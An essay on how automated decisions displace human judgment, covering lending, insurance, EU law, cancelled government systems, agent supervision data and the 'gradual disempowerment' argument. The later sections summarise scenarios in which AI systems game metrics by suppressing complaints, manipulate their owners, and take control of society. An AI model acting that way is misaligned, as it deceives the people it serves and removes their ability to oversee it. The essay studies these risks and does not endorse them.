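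The review *Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that AI reduces clinicians' unaided skill. The Norwegian result is evidence against this effect, which remains plausible but unproven over periods of months. But a lender that has trained no underwriters for twenty years has too few to take over the decisions again, even if those who remain have forgotten nothing.

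### Missing evidence

Lenders learn whether the people they approve repay, but not whether the people they refuse would have. Suppose software refuses 100 applicants, of whom 70 would have repaid. An underwriter approves ten of them, and three default. The lender's records show three bad loans that the software would have avoided and seven good ones that it would have missed, but they don't show that 63 of the people still refused would have repaid. The underwriter and her manager can therefore see her mistakes much more easily than the software's, and both may conclude that she should override less.

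High-side overrides are even harder to defend to a supervisor who wants proof that they work, because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Appeals can supply some of the missing evidence. ProPublica reported that a member of Congress who questioned Cigna about PXDX cited a reversal rate of about 80 percent for appeals against refusals to authorise treatment in advance. Those refusals did not go through PXDX, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure cannot be applied to all denials. Patients may not know whether software was involved. In some lawsuits, insurers have denied that an algorithm handled the plaintiffs' claims, and Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that proving otherwise can be difficult.

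### When people do overrule the software

Earlier studies found that people sometimes overrule software readily, and for good reason. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the staff of a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports to investigate. In 2016 the county began showing them a risk score for each report. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and the researchers later calculated the correct ones. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

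This is good evidence that reviewers don't inevitably defer to software. But the hotline staff had also heard the caller's account, so they could compare it with the score. An underwriter who sees only the data the software used would find such a fault harder to notice.

People can also distrust software too much. In the *Algorithm Aversion* experiments (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), watching an algorithm make forecasts made people less willing to bet on it over a human forecaster, even when they had seen it do better than the human. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), by contrast, participants gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

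One difference is that the first group had seen the algorithm's mistakes. An underwriter rarely sees the good borrowers her software rejects, so she may never have the experience that made Dietvorst's participants distrust an algorithm.

### How users supervise AI agents

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions in a day, which can add greatly to a reviewer's caseload. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20 percent of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops), compared with 5 percent for people who had used it about ten times.

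Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step. The figures are consistent with this, but other explanations are possible. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before 750 sessions, so the experienced users may have been more trusting from the start. Not every interruption is a correction, either. In 32 percent of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or correcting the agent, while in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data also come from a single product that people use mainly for programming.

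A fall in approvals per action can mean either less control or better-aimed control. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous. A user who has to approve every action, and is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, stops one or two of the ten. Now suppose an automated filter shows her only 50 actions, including nine of the dangerous ones, and that with less to read she catches two thirds of those nine. She then stops six. But if the filter shows her only one of the dangerous actions, she can stop one at most. In both cases her approvals fall from 1,000 to 50, and only someone who knew which actions the filter had allowed without her review could tell the two cases apart.

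People seem to look harder at a few important decisions than at many small ones. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3 percent of its requests to take a single action. Some of the rejected plans may have been safe ones that the user didn't like.

In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. The check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks risky ones. In the experiment, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. The human testers had caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their approval to the automated check would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 percent.

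These numbers are strong evidence against asking people to approve every action. Many users had already stopped approving each one, and 62 percent had at some point switched the prompts off or told Claude Code not to ask again about certain commands. Users keep their formal authority because they can return to manual approval. But while the check is on, Anthropic decides which actions count as dangerous, so much of the real authority over single actions passes to the company. The prompts were removed partly because testers didn't review them properly, just as the car lender sent fewer applications to its underwriters as its managers gained confidence in the software.

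### Handing judgment to an assistant

An AI system that only gives advice can also end up making the decision if the user stops questioning it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude by whether they could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to act against their values. The most common severe problem was the potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

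Some users handed over personal decisions almost completely. They repeatedly asked "what should I say" in romantic conversations and seemed to send the AI's answers word for word. A few later regretted messages they felt were not really their own. In most conversations, however, the researchers could not see what the user did next, so their rates measure only the potential for harm.

Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users chose to rate. The cause is uncertain, because the kinds of people leaving ratings may have changed. Users rated the conversations containing such cases more favourably than average. A company that trains its models to win immediate approval could therefore encourage people to defer, even if they would regret it later.

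Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, offers a simple model of how reliance might grow. If ε is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice, its value in the next round is

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η measures how strongly the advice builds reliance and δ how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.10 and δ is 0.05, someone who starts with no reliance follows the advice 37 percent of the time after five rounds and 54 percent after ten. The share eventually settles at η/(η + δ), or two thirds. Oberman calls the equation a caricature. It assumes that use deepens reliance, and it leaves out people who use advice to form a plan of their own.

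Deferring to an AI does not always reduce people's control over their lives. In Sharma and colleagues' view, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost no power. Oberman describes a driver who stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right, and a year later cannot work out the route alone. She loses little as long as the directions are good, but she may no longer notice when they are bad.

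## What has restored human decisions

Most of the pressures that stop reviewers from overriding software come from their own organisations, so the pressure to restore human judgment often has to come from outside. A law can give people a right to a human decision, and a court or government can make an organisation withdraw a system. In lending, such rights have so far produced more explanations than human decisions. Withdrawals have done more to restore human decisions, but most of the well-documented ones involved public bodies, which do not lose customers to rivals when they return to slower methods.

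### The European right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may still decide by software alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

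The word "solely" left a gap. If a credit bureau calculates scores and a bank employee refuses everyone who scores badly, the bureau can argue that it made no decision, and the bank can argue that a person decided.

In July 2018, a woman applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 loan. SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau, gave her a score of 85.96 percent, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk". The bank refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of payment problems, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. When she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score, it cited trade secrecy and replied that its customers made the actual decisions.

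The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The referring German court had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU therefore held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, because the bureau would not count as the decision-maker and the bank does not know how the score works. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked to the bureau's real authority rather than the bank's formal authority. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains.

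The ruling therefore depends on how lenders behave. As Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, the score counted as a decision because of a finding of fact about their behavior. A bank whose staff often accept people with low scores might fall outside the ruling, so override rates could become legal evidence. In 2018 and 2019, US mortgage lenders approved 39.6 percent of the applications that their software rejected, so they were far from refusing almost all of them.

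German courts have since disagreed about who has to prove such reliance. In *Kein Anspruch auf Erstellung eines automatisierten Scorewertes* (2025), an appeal court in Munich took the view that Article 22 does not forbid a bureau to calculate scores, and that courts must examine in each case whether the lender's decision depended on one. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a regional court in Bayreuth was more favourable to applicants, presuming that a company that pays for a bureau's scores relies on them decisively unless proven otherwise.

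The woman's own case ended in November 2025, more than seven years after the refusal. An administrative court in Wiesbaden told the data protection authority to make SCHUFA explain which of her data it had used, which mattered most and how changes in them would have altered the score. She did not win a new decision on the loan. In April 2025, SCHUFA had announced a simpler score, with 12 criteria instead of more than 250, so that consumers can work out their own result. The new score involves no more human judgment than the old one.

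In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), an Austrian case, the CJEU made the duty to explain automated decisions more precise. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (SCL, *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, 2025). The court held that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to take the matter to an authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*, 2025).

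An explanation is most useful when the data are wrong. If Ellen Marsh lived in Austria and learned that a debt she had already paid was lowering her score, she could have the record corrected, and the software would calculate a new score. But if the record were correct and her only argument was the hospital letter, she would need a person to read it.

Even the right to human intervention helps few people if they have to ask for it. Suppose a lender's software refuses 10,000 applicants, 2 percent of them request a review, and the reviewer reverses one in ten of those refusals, or 20 in total. If she reviewed all 10,000 and reversed the same share, she would reverse 1,000. The real difference would probably be smaller, since people with a good case are more likely to ask.

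### Oversight duties and their start dates

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that under this article a person must be able to override decisions but need not be present at each one. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills, as *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains.

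These EU duties do not yet apply to credit scoring. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported.

When they do apply, the duties will protect a lender's power over individual cases and give it a way to switch the system off. But a lender that has let most of its underwriters go could lack the people to make decisions without the software, and the Act does not require lenders to keep staff in reserve.

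Britain has relaxed its version of Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let organisations make significant decisions by software alone without fitting one of the old exceptions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the new rules as "allow-with-safeguards" in place of "ban-with-exceptions". The tighter restriction still applies to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records, according to Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data Use and Access Act 2025*. For ordinary credit decisions, applicants can still ask for human intervention and contest the result, so the main loss is the presumption against automation. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed its own changes to the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

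In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its specific reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. The Act also encouraged lenders to use scores. American borrowers have no general right to a human decision, and a lender can meet its duty to give reasons with software that picks the factors that lowered the score most and prints them in a letter. Marsh might read that she had "delinquent past credit obligations", which she already knew.

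### Oversight that nobody really carries out

A legal duty to involve a person in automated decisions may do harm if the person cannot do the job. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies. It found that they assume people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, though most of the evidence suggests people cannot. The promise of oversight then makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable, so an agency can adopt a system it could not otherwise have justified. If the system harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the person overseeing it.

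Rules that apply only to fully automated decisions have another weakness, because an organisation can escape them by adding someone who approves everything. If ProPublica's account is right, Cigna's doctors did little more than that when they denied claims.

An experiment for the European Commission supports Green's doubts about reviewers. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were just as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. Yet governments continue to rely on human oversight. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes a human reviewer as fast becoming the default safeguard in US proposals for AI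 in government.

One reply to Green is that oversight fails under some conditions and works under others. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research as mixed and cites cases in which operators caught a system's errors. It argues that an overseer needs enough power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, control over her own actions, and the right intentions. The child-abuse hotline staff in Allegheny County, who had heard the callers themselves, came close to meeting these conditions. The professionals in the Commission's experiment had less information to compare with the system's advice.

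The wording of the law also matters. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) observes that Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require only that a human take part in the decision, which a rubber stamp satisfies, while the AI Act requires oversight to be effective. Someone who watches a system and steps in when it goes wrong may protect people better than someone who signs every decision. Anthropic's experience with permission prompts supports this.

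But a law that requires effective oversight has little force until someone tests whether the oversight works. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* called for compulsory tests while the Act was still a proposal. It cites the self-driving car that killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for the operator to exercise the right to take control.

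A lender could test its underwriters' oversight simply, by slipping 200 files with a wrong recommendation into their work each year. The number they caught would show whether the oversight was real (150, for example) or a formality (ten). The test might also have the benefit of making underwriters more careful if they knew about it.

Green's remedy also depends on evidence. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show that its proposed form of oversight works, and the public would then have to approve the plan. Green and the defenders of oversight therefore differ mainly over who should bear the burden of proof, which Green places on the agency.

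The complaint that nominal oversight legitimises bad systems is strongest where a system would not be used without that oversight. A legislature, for example, might refuse to let an agency use an algorithm without the reassurance of a human reviewer. In US lending, the law already lets software refuse applicants, so abolishing a nominal review would leave the software in place and remove the one person who might occasionally object.

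### Sixty-one cancelled systems

Governments have withdrawn many automated systems. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. More than half were in policing and law, and 12 were used to detect benefit fraud or administer benefits.

Only 31 of the 61 had been in full use. Nine had reached a trial, three were still in development, and the other 18 were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, mostly on facial recognition. A city that bans facial recognition before its police depend on it prevents lock-in, which is much easier than reversing it.

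Cancellations usually had several causes. In 31 cases officials doubted that the system worked, in 26 civil society groups had criticised it, in 24 journalists had investigated it, and in 19 legal action played a part. Some of the legal action consisted of new bans. Redden and colleagues count ten legal challenges. Eight succeeded, one was still undecided, and one ended because the authority dropped the system before the court could review it.

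These cancellations are evidence that reversal is possible, but not of how often it happens. The researchers searched for cancelled systems and did not count those that stayed in use, so nobody can calculate a cancellation rate from their data. They also relied on experts' tips and public documents, which are more likely to cover scandals than systems that an agency dropped quietly. A better count would be hard to make because few governments keep a public list of the systems they use.

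### Who stopped them, and how long it took

Australia's welfare agency began the scheme known as Robodebt in 2016. Its software compared the income people reported while claiming benefits with the annual income in their tax records. If the figures did not match and the person did not supply payslips, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months, then claimed benefits for six months while earning nothing. The software would have attributed A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, treated the A$13,000 that fell in her months on benefits as unreported income, and billed her for the supposed overpayment.

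Redden and colleagues report that the scheme ran for nearly four years, even though official reviews, press coverage and protests had shown its faults. A tribunal cancelled the debts of some people who appealed, but it could only change individual cases, and the agency kept using the same method on everyone else. The government abandoned the method only after it conceded a test case in the Federal Court in November 2019, and the following year it agreed to repay about A$720 million.

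The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) linked records from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil rights groups and a trade union sued the state, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. SyRI had existed since 2014, but the authorities had used it in only a few places.

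Michigan's unemployment agency used the MiDAS system from 2013 to 2015 to accuse people of fraud automatically. As in Australia, people had to prove their innocence, and some lost their homes or went bankrupt over false accusations. The state stopped the automated accusations under pressure from the federal government and a federal lawsuit. In 2017 its legislature required the agency by law to detect fraud manually. This is the clearest return to human decisions among the public cases, because the state also barred the agency from going back to the software.

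England reversed course much faster. After the pandemic forced schools to cancel exams in 2020, the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to award A-level grades, which decide most university places. The algorithm combined teachers' rankings of their pupils with each school's past results, and it lowered almost 40 percent of the grades teachers had proposed. Pupils received their results on 13 August and protested. On 17 August the government let them keep the teacher's grade wherever it was higher. Redden and Grant wrote in *Learning from cancelled systems* that the episode had exposed many of the deepest concerns about bias in algorithms.

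The Australian and English systems differed more in who noticed their errors than in the size of those errors. Hundreds of thousands of English families received the algorithm's results on the same morning, days before universities filled their places. Robodebt sent its letters to people one at a time. Many recipients were poor or ill and had no way of knowing that others had received the same letter. Loan refusals are more like Robodebt's letters than exam results because applicants also receive them separately.

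### Whether the old method survived

The speed of the English reversal also owed much to luck. Ofqual had already collected the teachers' grades to use in the algorithm, so the government could switch to them without asking anyone to do new work. Teachers had graded generously, and the share of A and A* grades rose to about 38 percent, from about 25 percent in 2019. Exams marked by people returned in 2022, after the pandemic had interrupted them for only two years.

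In the Netherlands, human investigators had always followed up SyRI's warnings. When the court stopped the system, they lost a source of leads, but the country did not have to rebuild the profession.

Before Robodebt, Australian staff examined about 20,000 mismatches a year, while the software could send that many notices in a week. Returning to staff checks would have meant either hiring about fifty times as many people or examining about one fiftieth as many cases. A welfare agency can accept the second option because it can leave doubtful overpayments alone, but a lender that left most applications unprocessed would lose that business.

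Contracts can also make it expensive to return to human decisions. Indiana paid IBM to automate its welfare system, which then wrongly denied thousands of people food stamps, health cover and other benefits. Redden and colleagues report that the contract bound the state even though the system did not work as promised, and that the two sides sued each other. In David's terms, this is a quasi-irreversible investment, and it arose within a few years.

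### A company that hired people again

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known private example. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring human agents again so that customers could always reach one.

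Klarna's reversal was only partial, since the AI continued to handle most of the chats, and it affected customer service, not lending decisions. Klarna could hire quickly because many other companies still employed customer service staff and new staff need relatively little training. The Chinese small-business lender that brought back loan officers in 2023 could also hire them from its competitors.

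| System | Who stopped it | Time in use | What people went back to | Could a rival gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Government, after a court case | Nearly 4 years | Debts only with better evidence of income | No |
| SyRI, Netherlands | Court | About 6 years | Investigators, who had never left | No |
| MiDAS, Michigan | State, under federal pressure, then its legislature | 2 years | Fraud checks by staff | No |
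| A-level grades, England | Government, after protests | 4 days | Grades that teachers had already given | No |
| Klarna's customer service | Management | About 15 months | More staff, alongside the AI | Yes |

### What systems without rivals can test

People who claim unemployment benefit in Michigan cannot switch to a cheaper and faster agency, so the state lost no claimants when it went back to manual fraud checks, which it paid for with public money. The public cases therefore test only part of the account of lock-in. They show that organisations could usually still do the work manually after a few years of automation, sometimes on a smaller scale, but not whether they could afford to do so while competitors kept their software.

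Public bodies also face cost pressure, though less than companies do. Australia's government had counted on Robodebt's savings in its budget, which gave it a reason to defend the scheme long after complaints began. But a government can absorb a loss that would ruin a company, so reversal would probably be harder for a lender than these public cases suggest.

Competition can also work in people's favour. The Australians who received false debt notices could not move to another welfare agency, so the government could ignore them for years. Klarna's customers could choose another way to pay, and its managers changed course without a court order, though there is no good evidence that Klarna had lost business to a rival. The lesson for lending is limited, because a customer who dislikes a chatbot can complain or leave, but an applicant refused by software was never a customer, and the lender may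 not notice the lost business.

If a law binds every lender at once, no lender loses applicants to a faster rival. The SCHUFA ruling has this advantage in principle because it applies throughout the EU, but enforcement has relied on individual complaints against individual companies, and one complaint took seven years. A regulator that set a common date and checked every lender would come closer to binding them all at once. The AI Act could work this way from December 2027 if the authorities test whether oversight is effective.

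The age of the systems is another reason for caution in applying these cases to mortgages. None of the five had been in use for more than about six years when it was stopped or scaled back, so many of the people who had done the work before were still available. US mortgage lenders began to adopt automated underwriting in 1995, and an underwriter who was 35 that year is now 66.

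## The gradual disempowerment argument, premise by premise

Lenders handed decisions to software over several decades, mostly to cut costs or to satisfy the companies that bought their loans. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity as a whole could give up its influence in a similar way, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

Their paper makes six core claims. Combined with what it says about competition, they come down to five premises:

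1. AI becomes a more competitive substitute for people in nearly every role.
2. Competition penalises organisations that keep people involved.
3. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation.
4. As that need falls, votes, purchases and regulation also lose force, and failures spread between the economy, culture and the state.
5. People cannot undo the result.

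If all five premises are true, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder version relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the more severe version, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

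A conclusion that needs five premises can be much less likely than any one of them. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about a 33 percent chance. That would still be a very large risk, since the outcome could include human extinction, according to "Gradual Disempowerment".

### Earlier versions

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, expected machine learning to help most with goals that are easy to measure. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can measure safety. An AI system that has to reduce the count might at first prevent crime, then switch to discouraging complaints if that lowers the count more. People would correct such measures until the systems became too complex for them to understand. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. The essay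 also describes AI systems that seek influence for themselves, but Kulveit's argument does not require such systems.

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagines a "production web" of automated companies. Companies that let software manage their staff outperform those that don't, and begin to trade mainly with each other. Critch tells several versions of the story, varying whether managers lose their jobs before or after engineers and whether banks automate or become irrelevant, but the ending is the same. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she soon rejoins them. Changing one company or one AI system would therefore not be enough to change the outcome, because competition would push others to take the same steps.

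AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) presents a shorter argument. According to this argument, AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people hand most decisions to them, and the systems use manipulation to take over others. Humans then no longer control the future, and the outcome is bad by human standards.

Kulveit and his co-authors place more emphasis than their predecessors on why institutions have served people until now. If institutions did so because they depended on people, the past is a poor guide to how they will act once that dependence ends.

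### AI as a substitute for people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may not create new work for the people it displaces, even though earlier technology usually did. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the harder ones. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to know what to calculate, whereas AI may be able to do both.

It cannot yet do whole jobs reliably. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The tasks resembled real work more closely than most benchmarks do, and Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*,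 reported. A month later Epoch tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met its standard for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

*ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes another test, in which 18 models worked simulated nine-hour days. Their responsibilities changed during the day, and they had to follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, while 13 models completed fewer than 20 percent. Even a model that completed about 70 percent of its workdays would need supervision.

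The writer Ethan Mollick, who tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, judged it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). He notes that this excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

Substitution in nearly every role is therefore still a forecast, though these results make it plausible for office work. Tests of this kind provide little evidence about nursing or plumbing, or about whether customers would accept a machine in place of a person they trust.

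High wages would not disprove the forecast either. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and 900 machines, each able to do one unit of work a day. Every product takes one unit of work, spread evenly over 100 tasks. Workers can do any task, but machines can do only the automated ones.

| Tasks automated | Products per day | Extra products from one more worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 50 | 200 | 2 |
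| 80 | 500 | 5 |
| 95 | 1,000 | 1 |

While workers are scarce, automating a task frees them for the remaining tasks and makes their work more valuable. Once machines can do almost everything, an extra worker adds no more output than an extra machine. If pay follows what a worker adds, it rises fivefold and then falls back to where it started, although the economy has grown tenfold. If the owners then automate the last five tasks and build another 9,000 machines, people do only 1 percent of the work. Kulveit and colleagues draw a similar curve, in which wages collapse before automation is complete. Real economies adjust in ways this example leaves out, but it shows why rising wages would be weak evidence that people will remain necessary.

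### The penalty for keeping people

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind, possibly until they can no longer compete. AI systems decide faster than people, and a company can copy a trained system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also have to follow rules on wages and safety that don't apply to software.

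The paper adds that people stop preparing for work they expect AI to take over. A student who thinks software will soon do all underwriting chooses another career. Lenders then find fewer underwriters, which gives them a reason to automate sooner, even if the software is not quite ready.

Lending is a direct test of the competitive penalty, because lenders compete and their use of human judgment leaves records. The evidence supports a weaker claim than Kulveit's: competition removes human review when the review costs more than it brings in, which happens mostly with small loans and clear cases. Some car lenders kept their underwriters for years while competing with automated rivals, and US mortgage lenders departed from the software's recommendation in about 9 percent of applications.

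That result might not last, because better models and faster rivals make review less profitable. Lending is therefore evidence of how the pressure works, but it cannot show how many decisions would still be worth a person's time if AI were better than people at almost all of them.

Automation could also replace human workers without defeating human purposes. A fully automated company could compete as well as any other while serving its shareholders. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, reports the economist Tyler Cowen's objection that people will own individual AI systems and so control them. AI Impacts records a related objection, that people already own software far superior to them without seeming to lose power to it.

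Mowshowitz replies that owners who insist on directing their systems will lose to owners who let the systems act alone. He considers this an unstated premise of Kulveit's argument. He also expects some people to deliberately give AI systems full independence.

His reply shows how owners could lose power over individual decisions, but an owner without that power can still set the goal. A bank that reviews no applications itself can still raise its approval cutoff when losses grow. It is harder for an owner to find out whether the system is pursuing her goal. Christiano imagines investors who try to use their profits to change the world, surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. If an owner's advisers are AI systems that she cannot check, she has formal authority over the company but little real authority.

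Owning a large share of today's economy may not be enough to keep power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. This is good evidence that wealth can fail to preserve relative power during rapid growth. But the aristocracy lost power to other people, so the example does not show that power would pass to machines.

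### Why institutions serve people

Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because customers pay for it, and customers can pay mainly because they work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that about 60 percent of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and that consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. If AI did most of the work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want.

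States also depend on people for taxes and for soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. "Gradual Disempowerment" gives the rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue, as its closest real example of a state with less need for its citizens. Its government can pay to keep the elite and the army loyal, and has less reason to give everyone else a say.

"Gradual Disempowerment" makes a similar argument about culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can repeat and develop ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology could survive without human followers.

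A sceptic can answer that institutions also look after people they do not need. Governments pay pensions to people who will never work again. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. On this view, the rights and habits people established when the state depended on them can outlast that dependence.

Neither example settles the matter, because Norway still needs its workers, and pensioners have votes, working relatives and the support of workers who expect to be old themselves. A real test would require a society that could do without nearly all of its people, and none has existed. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this makes the influence of dependence hard to recognise, and it also makes that influence hard to measure.

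Mowshowitz accepts the overall argument but doubts that taxation matters much for representation. He thinks people's influence rests more on their ability to rebel or to stop working. If he is right, a state could stop relying on its citizens' taxes without much effect on democracy, but replacing its police and soldiers with machines would be far more dangerous.

The automation of lending provides almost no evidence about this premise, because banks replaced many underwriters but still needed borrowers, who repaid their loans out of wages. A comparable case would be a banking industry that no longer made any money from people.

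### Votes, purchases and laws

People can also influence institutions deliberately, for example by striking, boycotting a company or voting. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these methods become less effective as people become less necessary. A strike has little effect if AI can do the strikers' work. A boycott by a tenth of consumers costs companies 7 percent of their sales if consumers buy 70 percent of what companies sell, but only 1 percent if consumers buy 10 percent.

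Voting might seem safer because it does not depend on income. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, so most kinds of disempowerment are a political problem with political remedies.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that a remedy in one part of society often relies on another part continuing to work. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This prevents poverty, but people now depend on the government for income, while the government no longer depends on them for revenue. Voters could demand more direct power over the government, but that would give more power to whoever shapes public opinion. The government could regulate AI-generated media to protect public opinion, but it would then have more control over what voters believe.

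An economist can leave the problem to politics, and a political scientist can leave it to an informed public, even though neither has shown that the whole arrangement works. The paper also describes how trouble in one part of society can spread to others. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to influence government policy and public attitudes, and AI companies have similar reasons to resist regulation.

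These examples show only that failures can spread. Tobacco companies eventually faced strict laws, and governments have broken up monopolies. Kulveit's premise holds only if the harmful influences are stronger than the corrections, and the paper does not estimate the strength of either.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, mainly objects that Kulveit's feedback loops all reinforce the danger. He argues that people appear as onlookers, although periods of rapid technological change have often produced organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička adds that the professionals whom AI threatens may organise better than earlier workers could, and that Europe, China and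 the United States may follow different paths.

His examples make a passive society look unlikely, but they don't show that resistance succeeds. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. The writers had leverage because studios still needed them, and Kulveit expects that kind of leverage to disappear. Resistance is most likely to work early, before AI has replaced the people who resist.

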